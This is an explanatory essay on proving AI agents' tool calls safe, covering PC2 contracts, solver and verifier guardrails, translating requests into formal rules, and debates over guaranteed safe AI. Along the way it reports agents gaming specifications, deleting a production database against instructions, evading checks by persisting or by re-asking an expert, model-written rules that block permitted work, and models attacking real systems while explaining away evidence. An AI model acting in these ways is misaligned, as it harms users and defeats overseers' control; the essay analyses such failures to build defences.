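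The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. The tool that pays out this fee has the precondition that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. The agent tries to collect early and fails. Once it can prove that both conditions are met, the Airlock pays without asking the family, so the family can't withhold a fee that the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass before the conditions are met, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

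### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns any sequence of requests and proofs, including those of a malicious agent. Once a contract has started, its constraint holds at every moment until the contract closes, even in the middle of a call. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The tool models cover every state that can occur during an enabled call or a control step.
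- The control steps start the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint, and preserve the constraint from then on.
- The Airlock follows its procedure, so that the call it makes is the one whose proof it checked.

The proof goes step by step through the calls and control steps. Suppose the constraint holds when a call begins. The checker has accepted a proof of the obligation, so the obligation is true. The obligation covers the actual state, so the call is enabled and every outcome in the model satisfies the constraint. The actual outcome is one of these, so the constraint holds during the call and when the next step begins. For control steps, the third assumption replaces the agent's proof.

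None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. But an agent that could reach the bank by another route could cause changes that the tool models leave out, so the Airlock has to isolate the agent. The theorem is about the recorded state, and Ciliberto and colleagues need further assumptions to connect that state to the real bank account.

Since the constraint is a safety property, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the invoices get paid. If a contract includes a deadline, the Airlock will begin to close the contract in time, but it can't finish the agent's task.

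Ciliberto and colleagues have published Lean-checked definitions and proofs for the framework. Lean can't check whether a particular bank limits its fees to 10 euros or whether a contract expresses what the parties wanted.

The paper also doesn't evaluate PC2 in practice. It doesn't report how often an agent finds the proofs it needs, how long this takes, or how many useful tasks the agent completes. It proposes measuring all of this, and also counting rejected calls so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything. Current models would probably have little trouble with the proofs for simple budgets and lists of recipients. It is much less clear how they would do with a constraint that involves many tools and a lot of hidden information.

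### A solver's answer as proof

Other systems also promise to prove agents' actions safe, but they mean different things by "proof". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, rely on an SMT solver. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and ordinary software translates the action into a formula. The solver then looks for values that satisfy

state ∧ action ∧ policy.

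If such values exist, the system treats them as a proof of safety and runs the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action. The agent doesn't have to supply a proof, and the system ignores any it offers.

A solution to this formula shows that the action *can* turn out well. To be safe, it must turn out well in every case. The two are the same only if the formula fixes every value, so that there is just one possible outcome. The fourth invoice shows the difference. With 4,180 euros already spent, the new total is 4,995 plus the fee:

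| Information about the fee | Can the total stay within 5,000? | Can the total exceed 5,000? | Is the payment safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 4 euros | yes | no | yes |
| exactly 10 euros | no | yes | no |
| between 0 and 10 euros | yes, with no fee | yes, with a fee of 10 | no |

In the last row, the solver finds a solution with no fee, and a system that relied on that answer would make the payment. The solver should instead look for values that satisfy

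state ∧ action ∧ ¬policy,

and the system should run the action only if there are none. It should also confirm that "state ∧ action" has a solution. Otherwise, an action with no possible outcome would pass, which is the problem that enabledness solves in PC2.

The system that Wu and colleagues describe is in the fixed-value case. The amounts enter the formula as constants, the current state is a set of known facts, and each action has exactly one result, so their check is valid for the actions they model. But the two assumptions they state for their safety theorem don't include the requirement that each action have a single result. If a firm added an uncertain fee to the system, the check would become unsafe without any warning.

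The researchers tested the system on 90 short, script-generated tasks. A third of the tasks tried to get around a daily limit by splitting a payment, a third tried to change the limit or the agent's own privileges, and a third were legitimate. With five of the six models, the system blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate payment. The sixth model produced no valid runs. In one case, an agent transferred 350 euros and then tried to transfer 250 more under a limit of 500. A rule that checks each payment separately would have allowed both. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The attacks all tried to break limits that the researchers had written into the policy, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the system would handle attacks that nobody anticipated.

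For a budget like the firm's, a solver given the corrected question would do the same job as PC2, and the assistant wouldn't have to write proofs. The firm would have to trust the solver, unless the solver also produced a proof for a small checker, as in Sun and Su's framework for the Linux kernel. Proofs from the agent are more useful when a solver can't answer the question, for example when a script contains a loop.

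### A proof about the rule

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the code that checks an agent's actions. A language model turns a security request in ordinary English into a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. After some automatic tests, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets these conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the conditions. The finished function then checks each action the agent proposes, without further proofs.

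They compared VeriGuard with a simpler guardrail, in which a language model directly judges whether each action complies with the policy. The test was Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated tasks with four kinds of attack. Both defenses reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models, but the agents completed more of their tasks under VeriGuard:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defense (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed, simple guardrail (%) | Tasks completed, VeriGuard (%) |
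|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

The proofs probably don't explain much of VeriGuard's results. When Miculicich and colleagues added its parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the verifier. The way VeriGuard intervenes also matters a lot. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when VeriGuard halted only the offending tool call and told the agent which rule it had broken, it stopped every attack and agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. When it blocked the agent's whole action without an explanation, they completed 38.1%. A proof could still catch a rare bug that an attacker would eventually find, but testing against a fixed set of attacks is unlikely to show that benefit.

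The proof also depends on two unverified steps. A language model writes the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they match the original request. Another model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text each time the function runs. The firm's function might provably reject every account outside the supplier register and still approve a bad payment because the model passed it the wrong account number.

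### Receipts and after-the-fact checks

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a "proof" is a bundle of records attached to an action. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the bundle can contain approval receipts, the agent's assumptions, and material for replaying the action later. These records would help an auditor find out who approved a payment. But a genuine receipt can belong to a payment that exceeded the budget, because the receipt records an approval and doesn't prove anything about the outcome.

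*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses certificates in Lean. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition that a program can evaluate. The system checks the precondition, performs the action, checks the postcondition, and issues a certificate that covers both checks. A chain of certificates can document a series of actions. However, the system tests the postcondition only on the actual outcome. If an unexpected fee pushes a payment over budget, the system detects this only after the money is spent. PC2 avoids this problem by requiring a proof about all possible outcomes in advance.

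Preconditions can still prevent a lot of damage. Koomullil tested them on an agent that managed files in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. The agent's model, GPT-5, almost always refused to follow planted instructions, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its runs. The preconditions blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither method blocked any of six legitimate actions, such as deletions.

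All six failures came from the rules. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the system correctly blocked a sixth. In the other failure, the system let a recently changed file be moved because the rule for moving files had no condition on their age. Koomullil points out that the log of these failures can be used to identify exactly which rules need to be stricter, but in a real shared folder, the firm would get that log after the five files were gone.

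## From a request in ordinary language to a specification

Koomullil's checks worked exactly as written, but some of the rules were too loose. When a task arrives as a sentence in English, no rule exists at all until a person or a model writes one. This leads to the main objection to proving anything about an agent's actions:

1. A proof needs a formal statement to prove.
2. A request in ordinary language has no agreed formal meaning.
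3. Therefore, a checked proof can't show that the agent did what the user asked.

A proof needs a formal statement, which nobody disputes. The claim about ordinary language fits "clear out the old drafts" much better than the 5,000-euro budget.

### Three readings of "old drafts"

Here are three reasonable readings, where age(f) is the number of days since file f last changed:

- **A:** delete f if "draft" ∈ name(f) ∧ age(f) > 365.
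- **B:** delete f if ∃g. final(g, f), meaning that the folder also contains a file g with the same title, marked as final.
- **C:** move f to an archive if age(f) > 60.

They treat the files in the shared folder differently:

| File | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contract_draft`, signed but never renamed, unchanged for 14 months, no other version | delete | keep | archive |
| `offer_draft`, unchanged for two weeks, final version exists | keep | delete | keep |
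| `notes2`, a half-finished budget, unchanged for three months | keep | keep | archive |

Under any of these readings, the assistant could prove that it had treated every file correctly, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. But the signed contract would be gone under one reading, untouched under another and archived under the third, and the employee wanted at most one of these outcomes.

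So the objection is correct. Still, once somebody has chosen a reading of the request, a proof can show that the assistant followed it, though not that the reading is what the employee meant.

### Limits on harm

One reply is that proof-carrying code never proved that a program was useful either. The packet filters' postcondition was just "true", and the method was still worthwhile because the kernel's owner mainly cared about damage to the kernel. The firm could likewise use proofs to limit damage, for example with a budget and a list of approved recipients, and judge the quality of the assistant's work another way.

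I think this reply works for limits that stay the same whatever the user wants. A stray write to kernel memory does damage no matter what the filter is for, and the firm doesn't want to spend more than 5,000 euros, however the request is interpreted.

A rule against harmful actions fails when the harm depends on what the user wants. Deleting `offer_draft` is the purpose of the request under reading B but a loss under reading A. The firm can't write a rule against harmful deletions without deciding which deletions the employee wanted. It can archive files instead of deleting them so that mistakes can be undone, but archiving doesn't help when an email goes to the wrong person.

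### Specifications met in letter only

Even a precise specification can leave out something that everybody took for granted. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, so the database passed its tests but was useless. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that its bookings satisfy this contract even if the trip is unusable.

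A specification can also be too easy to satisfy because it assumes something impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a verification company, discusses an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. A model had to translate the false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was never true and the false claim became provable. PC2's enabledness requirement blocks a similar trick for tool calls, but it doesn't cover the contract's other assumptions.

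### How often models get the meaning wrong

Mathematical statements are already fairly precise, so they should be among the easier things to translate. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested this on 227 statements. Of the Lean translations written by a purpose-built agent, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% met the paper's standard for faithfulness. General-purpose models given a single attempt met that standard 19.8% to 27.3% of the time. Human reviewers checked the agent's 67 translations that compiled but failed the standard, and agreed that 54 were wrong. The tests included Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may well do better.

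Requests to agents show a similar gap between form and meaning. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, models write well-formed formulas in a common logic for specifications more than 90% of the time. But no study in the survey shows them getting the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts such errors into fabrication, mistranslation and omission. The worst kind of fabrication adds the desired conclusion as an assumption, which makes the proof trivial. A mistranslation can be as small as a missing pair of brackets. "No email may contain both a contract and the payroll" is ¬(contract ∧ payroll). Without the brackets, the formula becomes ¬contract ∧ payroll, which requires every email to contain the payroll.

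A translation can also get each sentence right but the policy as a whole wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) used five public access policies that exist both as prose and as formal rules in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*. One of the researchers and three Claude models wrote deny rules from the prose alone. Software then checked each rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy.

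One policy says that only the sales department may view invoices, but another of its rules lets auditors read them. A rule that denies access to everyone outside sales is a faithful translation of the sentence, and it locks out the auditors. Two of the five policies, one about documents and one about a workforce, contained explicit restrictions of this kind:

| Writer of the deny rules | Explicit restrictions that deny a permitted request | Permitted document requests denied (%) | Permitted workforce requests denied (%) |
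|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5 | 59.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2 | 78.0 |

The last two columns show what would happen if a firm used each writer's complete set of rules without checking it. In 97% of the cases where an explicit restriction wrongly denied a request, another rule in the policy permitted the request. Two policies are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the person did no better than the models.

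Of the 113 rules the models wrote, 12 had the opposite defect and applied to no request. One restricted "registered private receivers", although all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a rule can't deny anything wrongly, so a test for wrong denials won't find it. The researchers therefore also checked that each rule covered at least one request.

All these checks relied on an existing formal version of each policy. A firm that has only a prose policy has nothing to compare the translation with, and counting blocked actions is a poor substitute. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and applied the result to recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. In one set of runs, the agents already had handwritten guardrails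 for 23 of the rules, and the translated rules still blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record.

Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of the policy, which is probably part of the explanation. But a policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 86. They measured coverage but not how much useful work the agents could still do, so the result doesn't show whether the translation was accurate or just strict.

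### Translating the rules back

One way to look for errors is to translate each formal rule back into English and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested this on 714 sentences from four public datasets. In the paper's system, a model fills in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary software turns the form into a policy. The system then writes each rule out in English, and a separate call to a model judges whether the source sentence states that rule.

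The researchers graded the translations of 714 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They found 95.7% faithful and 31 with errors. The back-translation check sent about 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, five faulty translations would remain.

Tests of a policy's structure are much weaker. In the researchers' earlier system, such tests caught only 9.2% of planted errors. A rule can be well formed and still wrong, for example if it opens a patient's whole record when the source sentence allows access only to the medical identifier.

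These results are much better than the survey's figure for open-ended tasks, but the sentences were also much easier, since most already described who may do what. The check compares each rule only with its own sentence and the two before it, so it could easily miss the auditors in the invoice example. Even a faithful rule may not be enforced as written. The policy engine can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so the exported policy keeps them only as comments. A stricter version denies every permission that has a condition.

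Palumbo and colleagues hide the original text from the model that translates a rule back, so that it can't read the intended meaning into a badly written rule. They also compare the translated policy's decisions on recorded runs with those of a second model that reads the original text. They translated the airline's written policy ten times and revised each version until its decisions on the recorded runs all matched the second model's. On three new tasks, the agents' success rate still ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the version.

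Most of the analysed failures involved one customer's legitimate cancellation. The airline requires a covered reason only when the right to cancel depends on travel insurance, but the translated policies required one for every cancellation. The judge considered all three attempted cancellations in the recordings forbidden, so a rule against all cancellations would also have matched its verdicts. The translator and the judge were the same model, so they could agree because they shared a misreading.

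Back-translation doesn't prove that the rule means the same as the request, because a model or a person judges whether the two sentences match. Only the enforcement of the finished rule is mechanical.

### Separating cases and reviewed templates

Most employees can't check a formula, but they can usually say what should happen to a particular file. For two readings A and B, software can look for a file f on which they give different results:

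A(f) ≠ B(f).

In a shared folder, the software can apply every reading to every file and show the employee the files on which the readings give different outcomes. Here it would prompt the employee to choose what happens to `contract_draft`, and the answer would rule out at least two of the three readings. The employee only has to judge which outcome is right, because the software has already established that the readings differ on this file.

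This comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the readings share. If every reading deleted the signed contract, the software wouldn't ask about it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, "formalizer agents" that would also search for outcomes a contract permits but the parties may not want, such as the trip with mismatched dates. According to the survey, existing tools that ask users to resolve ambiguities reduce translation errors but don't eliminate them.

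Reviewed templates would leave less to translate. Ciliberto and colleagues propose them for recurring tasks such as payments and bookings. A template for tidying folders might have blanks for the minimum age, the words to look for in file names, and whether to archive or delete. It could also exclude every file in the firm's register of signed documents. A single proof could show that this exclusion works however the assistant fills in the blanks. People would still have to judge whether the template suits the request, whether the blanks contain the right values and whether the register is complete.

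The form that Habib and colleagues use offers some evidence for this approach. When a grammar restricted the model's output to the form, software could convert every answer into a policy, compared with 95.5% of answers without the grammar. But the 31 unfaithful translations also fitted the form.

### RefineAct

For most requests, nobody has written a specification or a template. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's production database. The user had told the agent not to make destructive changes without permission, but no software checked its actions against that instruction.

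RefineAct writes a new specification for each request and then checks the agent against it:

1. A model turns the request into a goal in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.
2. A model breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a condition that must hold before it and a result that holds afterwards. It also lists dangerous inputs, such as a command that deletes files.
3. Before each action, Prolog checks the input for these patterns and checks whether earlier steps have established the required condition. It can approve the action, ask for the user's confirmation, request a revision or reject the action.

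On 144 tasks with simulated tools, the share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%. Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, partly because agents could see from the feedback which step they had missed. A language model assigned these scores. The improvement is large, but a 39% failure rate is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

The main example in the paper shows how a specification can lose part of a request. The user writes, "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." RefineAct's plan is to check the balance and then make the transfer. The goal includes the $1,000 threshold, but the formal condition on the transfer is only that the balance is known, so Prolog establishes only that the agent checked the balance first. If the balance is $800, which is too low, the condition still holds, and the transfer depends on the user's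 confirmation.

Batole and colleagues identify unfaithful specifications as the main threat to the validity of their results. RefineAct also has a limit on enforcement: if an agent fails to correct an action after three attempts, it can go ahead with the last version it proposed, unless that version is its final answer. An agent could therefore get past the check by persisting with an action that fails it.

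### Verdicts fixed in advance

Some requirements may never have a useful formula. In PC2, the parties can agree that an expert's recorded verdict counts as the answer, as they do with the model that rates hotels in the travel contract. The firm could do the same for drafts by having a model answer the question "Is this file an old draft that nobody needs?" The constraint would then be

∀f. deleted(f) ⇒ verdict(f) = yes.

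The assistant can prove that a deletion satisfies this constraint because the verdicts are recorded. It must keep any file whose verdict is missing or pending. The proof shows that the expert approved every deletion, but whether the expert was right is still a matter of judgement.

The formula defines an agreed meaning for "old draft", which removes the objection about missing semantics. It also gives people a reason to deceive the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that somebody could write a hotel description to get a bad hotel a good rating. In the shared folder, the line "superseded, no longer needed" at the top of the contract might be enough to make the expert judge the contract an old draft.

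They recommend testing an expert on borderline and adversarial cases before appointing it, specifying what evidence it sees, and limiting repeated attempts to get a favourable verdict. Recording verdicts limits repeated attempts only if the evidence stays the same. If any change to a file counts as new evidence, the assistant could keep making trivial edits, such as adding a comma, and asking again until the expert says yes. The firm should therefore show the expert a copy of the file from before the assistant started work, along with information the assistant can't edit, such as the register of signed documents. These steps don't guarantee that the expert will agree with the employee, so the firm would also need to compare a sample of its verdicts with the employee's decisions.

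### Evidence files

A less formal approach is to accept an agent's judgement but make the agent record its basis. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), the programmer Niko Matsakis describes how he does this for software projects. For each requirement, the agent writes an evidence file that lists the inputs it used and explains in ordinary language why the program meets the requirement. An automatic test checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, but no program checks the explanation. If one of the inputs later changes, the test fails and the agent has to reconsider.

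Matsakis gives the example of a requirement that a warning appear prominently on every relevant form. "Prominent" is unlikely to have a mathematical definition, but an agent can still catch many forms where the warning is hard to see. Even when a requirement can be formalised, he doubts that programmers will want to write the formulas by hand, and he notes that finding a proof takes time and money. His tool requires the evidence to include any function or test that a programmer has linked to the requirement, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one.

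He expects the results to improve over time, because other agents can re-examine old explanations and find what the original agent overlooked. He calls this a "correctness ratchet". This seems sensible for maintaining software, where people can fix mistakes after finding them.

The office assistant's evidence file might include the claims that `notes2` hasn't changed for three months and that a newer file, `budget_final`, replaces it. Software can confirm the dates and that `budget_final` exists, but not that it replaces `notes2`, since it could be the budget for a different year. A later reviewer might notice this, but that would help the firm only if the assistant had archived `notes2` instead of deleting it.

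## From a model of the tools to what the tools do

Even with an agreed formula, a correct proof only shows what will happen if the tools behave as modeled. Necula and Lee could base their model on the manual of a processor, which works the same way on every run and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Most of the office assistant's tools belong to other people. A bank can introduce a new fee, a mailbox can fill up while the assistant is reading it, and a website may show different visitors different prices.

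### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

Ciliberto and colleagues name three assumptions that connect a proof to the world. Write w for the actual situation, s for the state that the contract refers to, and ρ(w, s) for "s correctly describes w". A description can be incomplete or cautious. For instance, a recorded maximum of 900 euros correctly describes an actual charge of 850. The assumptions are:

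- Coverage: the tool model includes every state that can really occur during a permitted call. If a call with input i can lead from s to s′, then D(i, s, s′).
- Fidelity: the state continues to describe the world. If ρ(w, s) holds before a permitted call, and the call leads to w′ and s′, then ρ(w′, s′) holds as well.
- Adequacy: a state that satisfies the constraint can only describe a safe world. In symbols, ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

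PC2's basic theorem already relies on coverage to keep the constraint true of the state. Fidelity links that state to the real bank account, and safety then follows from adequacy. Each of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the assistant has spent 4,162 euros and has proved that paying the fourth invoice, for 815 euros, will bring the total to at most 4,987. The bank has just introduced a 25-euro fee that the tool model doesn't include. The total becomes 4,162 + 815 + 25 = 5,002 euros, which exceeds the proved maximum, so coverage has failed.

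As an example of a failure of fidelity, suppose the firm's software reads the total from a copy of the account that the bank updates overnight. The assistant has spent 4,180 euros, but the copy still shows 3,270 because it leaves out today's payment of 900 euros and its 10-euro fee. The software calculates 3,270 + 815 + 10 = 4,095 and allows the fourth payment, which brings the real total to 5,005. A more generous tool model wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the starting figure.

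Adequacy fails if a fraudster phones the accounts department, pretends to be a supplier and gets someone to change the supplier's account number in the register to the fraudster's own. The assistant then pays the fraudster, which satisfies the constraint because the account is in the register. This happens even though the payment tool behaves as modelled and the records are accurate.

The same mishap can count as a different failure depending on what the firm takes its records to mean. If an entry in the register means "this account belongs to the supplier", the altered entry is false and the failure is one of fidelity. If it means only "an employee entered this account", the entry is true and the failure is one of adequacy. The 25-euro fee would also break fidelity if the firm recorded an assumed fee instead of the real one. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a hotel booking, where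 the record "the hotel confirmed this room" stays true after a cancellation but "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false. The parties therefore have to agree on what each field means before anyone can check whether its contents are right.

### Delayed obligations

A record can also be correct when the assistant reads it and out of date when the assistant acts. Because the Airlock's control steps continue in between, the agent in PC2 proves a delayed obligation. It chooses a number n and proves that the call is safe after any number of control steps up to n:

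∀s, s′. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ s ⇝ₙ s′) ⇒ the call is enabled at s′ and all its outcomes satisfy C.

Here s ⇝ₙ s′ means that s′ is reachable from s in at most n control steps. With n = 0, this is the ordinary obligation.

Suppose the fourth supplier bills in dollars. The invoice is worth 815 euros at the moment, and the model assumes that changes in the exchange rate can add at most 2 euros a minute. Control steps are one minute apart. With 4,162 euros spent and a fee of up to 10 euros, and ignoring any change during the payment itself, the highest possible total after n steps is

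4,162 + 815 + 10 + 2n = 4,987 + 2n.

This is 4,999 for n = 6 and 5,001 for n = 7, so a proof can allow for six minutes of delay but not for seven. If the assistant needs eight minutes to find a proof, the Airlock will refuse the payment, even if the exchange rate never moved. The assistant can start again from a newer reading, but it will have to be faster.

The value of n must be large enough that the call can run before the proof expires, but if it is too large, the statement may be false. The definition also rules out some calls unnecessarily, because the proof has to cover the states that the model includes in the middle of a control step, even though no call ever starts there. If the agent makes another call in the meantime, it needs a new proof based on a newer view.

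A better model of exchange rates would help a little, but a bank that guaranteed its rate for ten minutes would help much more, because the cost couldn't change during the delay.

### Sixteen bugs around verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence about where such assumptions fail in ordinary software. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several servers, which have to stay consistent with one another even when the network delays messages.

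The researchers read the code and its documentation, and tested the systems with unusual network traffic and file errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on this and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | a server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
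| Verification tools | 3 | a tool can accept an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | the specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. The verified program relies on assumptions about how this layer behaves, and all 11 bugs there came from mismatches between those assumptions and the layer's actual behavior.

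Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose one user stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. If the network then delivers the first update again, the server puts "NA" back. A third user can now see the reply but not the request it answers, which the proof was supposed to rule out. This is a failure of coverage, because the model left out the possibility that the network delivers a message twice.

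The zero in the last row is impressive because protocols of this kind are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. But they studied only three verified research prototypes, and they may have missed bugs deeper in the operating system or the proof tools.

The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of what users had to trust. The researchers' tests for this code detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A firm could similarly test its own interface to the bank. For instance, it could check what happens if a payment request times out and the software resends it. If the bank treats the repeat as a new request, it will pay the supplier twice.

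### A simulation with an internet connection

In other cases, the description of the whole environment is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

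Nobody had tried to prove these tests safe, but a proof based on the instructions would have been easy, because a model with no connection to the outside can't harm an outsider's computer. The proof would have been correct, but worthless as a guarantee, because it relied on the instructions to describe the tests accurately.

The models were poor judges of the assumption. Anthropic first concluded that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. After further analysis, it judged that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. For the most serious case, researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet connection was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led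 it to classify the environment as simulated.

An agent's statement about its surroundings is therefore weak evidence for an assumption that a proof depends on. Ordinary software can check this particular assumption by trying to reach an outside address before the agent starts and at intervals afterwards. The software would have to stop the test if an attempt succeeded.

### An older dispute about proofs

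Computer scientists and philosophers debated what program proofs can establish long before AI agents existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read its proof, discussed it and used it in their own work. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so those proofs wouldn't earn the same trust.

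Proof checkers have removed much of this objection, but people still have to read the statement a proof establishes, as the weakened theorem in Claude's compiler proof showed.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A proof can show that a program agrees with a model, but not that the model agrees with the world. In one of Smith's examples, the rising moon triggered a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack at an American early-warning station in Greenland in 1960. A proof that the software matched its specification would not have prevented this if nobody writing the specification had thought of the moon. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Smith for this distinction, and their assumptions of fidelity and adequacy are a way to state it.

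James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Fetzer argued that we can prove things about a program as a piece of mathematics, but that a program running on a physical machine is a causal process, and we can learn how it behaves only by observing it. The article drew angry letters from verification researchers.

Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. But a proof can guarantee what follows if the machine behaves as described, so people only have to check the description. The study of the three verified systems suggests that this is a real gain. The proofs seem to have removed protocol errors, which are the hardest to find by testing, and most of the remaining bugs were in short pieces of code that people could test.

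### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The dispute has since returned on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework combines a safety specification with a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability of harm. PC2 applies the same idea to tool calls.

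"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, someone has formally verified the model against the laws of physics. A level 5 guarantee needs no model because it holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels. For example, it might have a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with.

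In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can only have estimates for physical systems. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance. But according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software errors account for only about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission, so most of the risk would remain even with perfect software.

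Dickson expects even less where people are involved. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm someone would require simulating a human body, roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

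The defenders' best reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose author co-wrote the original proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is true, a proof can rely on it. PC2's tool models work the same way when they allow any fee up to 10 euros. A commenter on Dickson's essay also points out that the original proposals addressed narrower questions. Proving that a machine can't make certain known pathogens, for example, doesn't require simulating the human body.

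Another reply is to include the chance of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Such guarantees are therefore most useful over short periods, after which someone has to renew them. The defenders also want software to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious system when they differ. This works well for a drifting temperature, but it comes too late for a payment that has already gone to a fraudster.

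Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but making assumptions explicit only helps if somebody can check them.

AI may make the models easier to build. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of the approach accepts most of Dickson's specific points but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics. That has since happened, and there has been progress on models too. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes formal models of existing software and searches them for errors. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them previously unknown. But Specula worked from these systems' code. The firm can't see its bank's code, and no code exists for a supplier's employees or the currency market.

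Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours and writing a proof that covers all of them. This has the same drawback as a long delay in PC2. If the set includes everything a supplier might do, the model is certainly correct, but the assistant can't prove that the supplier will accept a late payment. To prove that, somebody would have to exclude some behaviours from the set and justify the exclusion.

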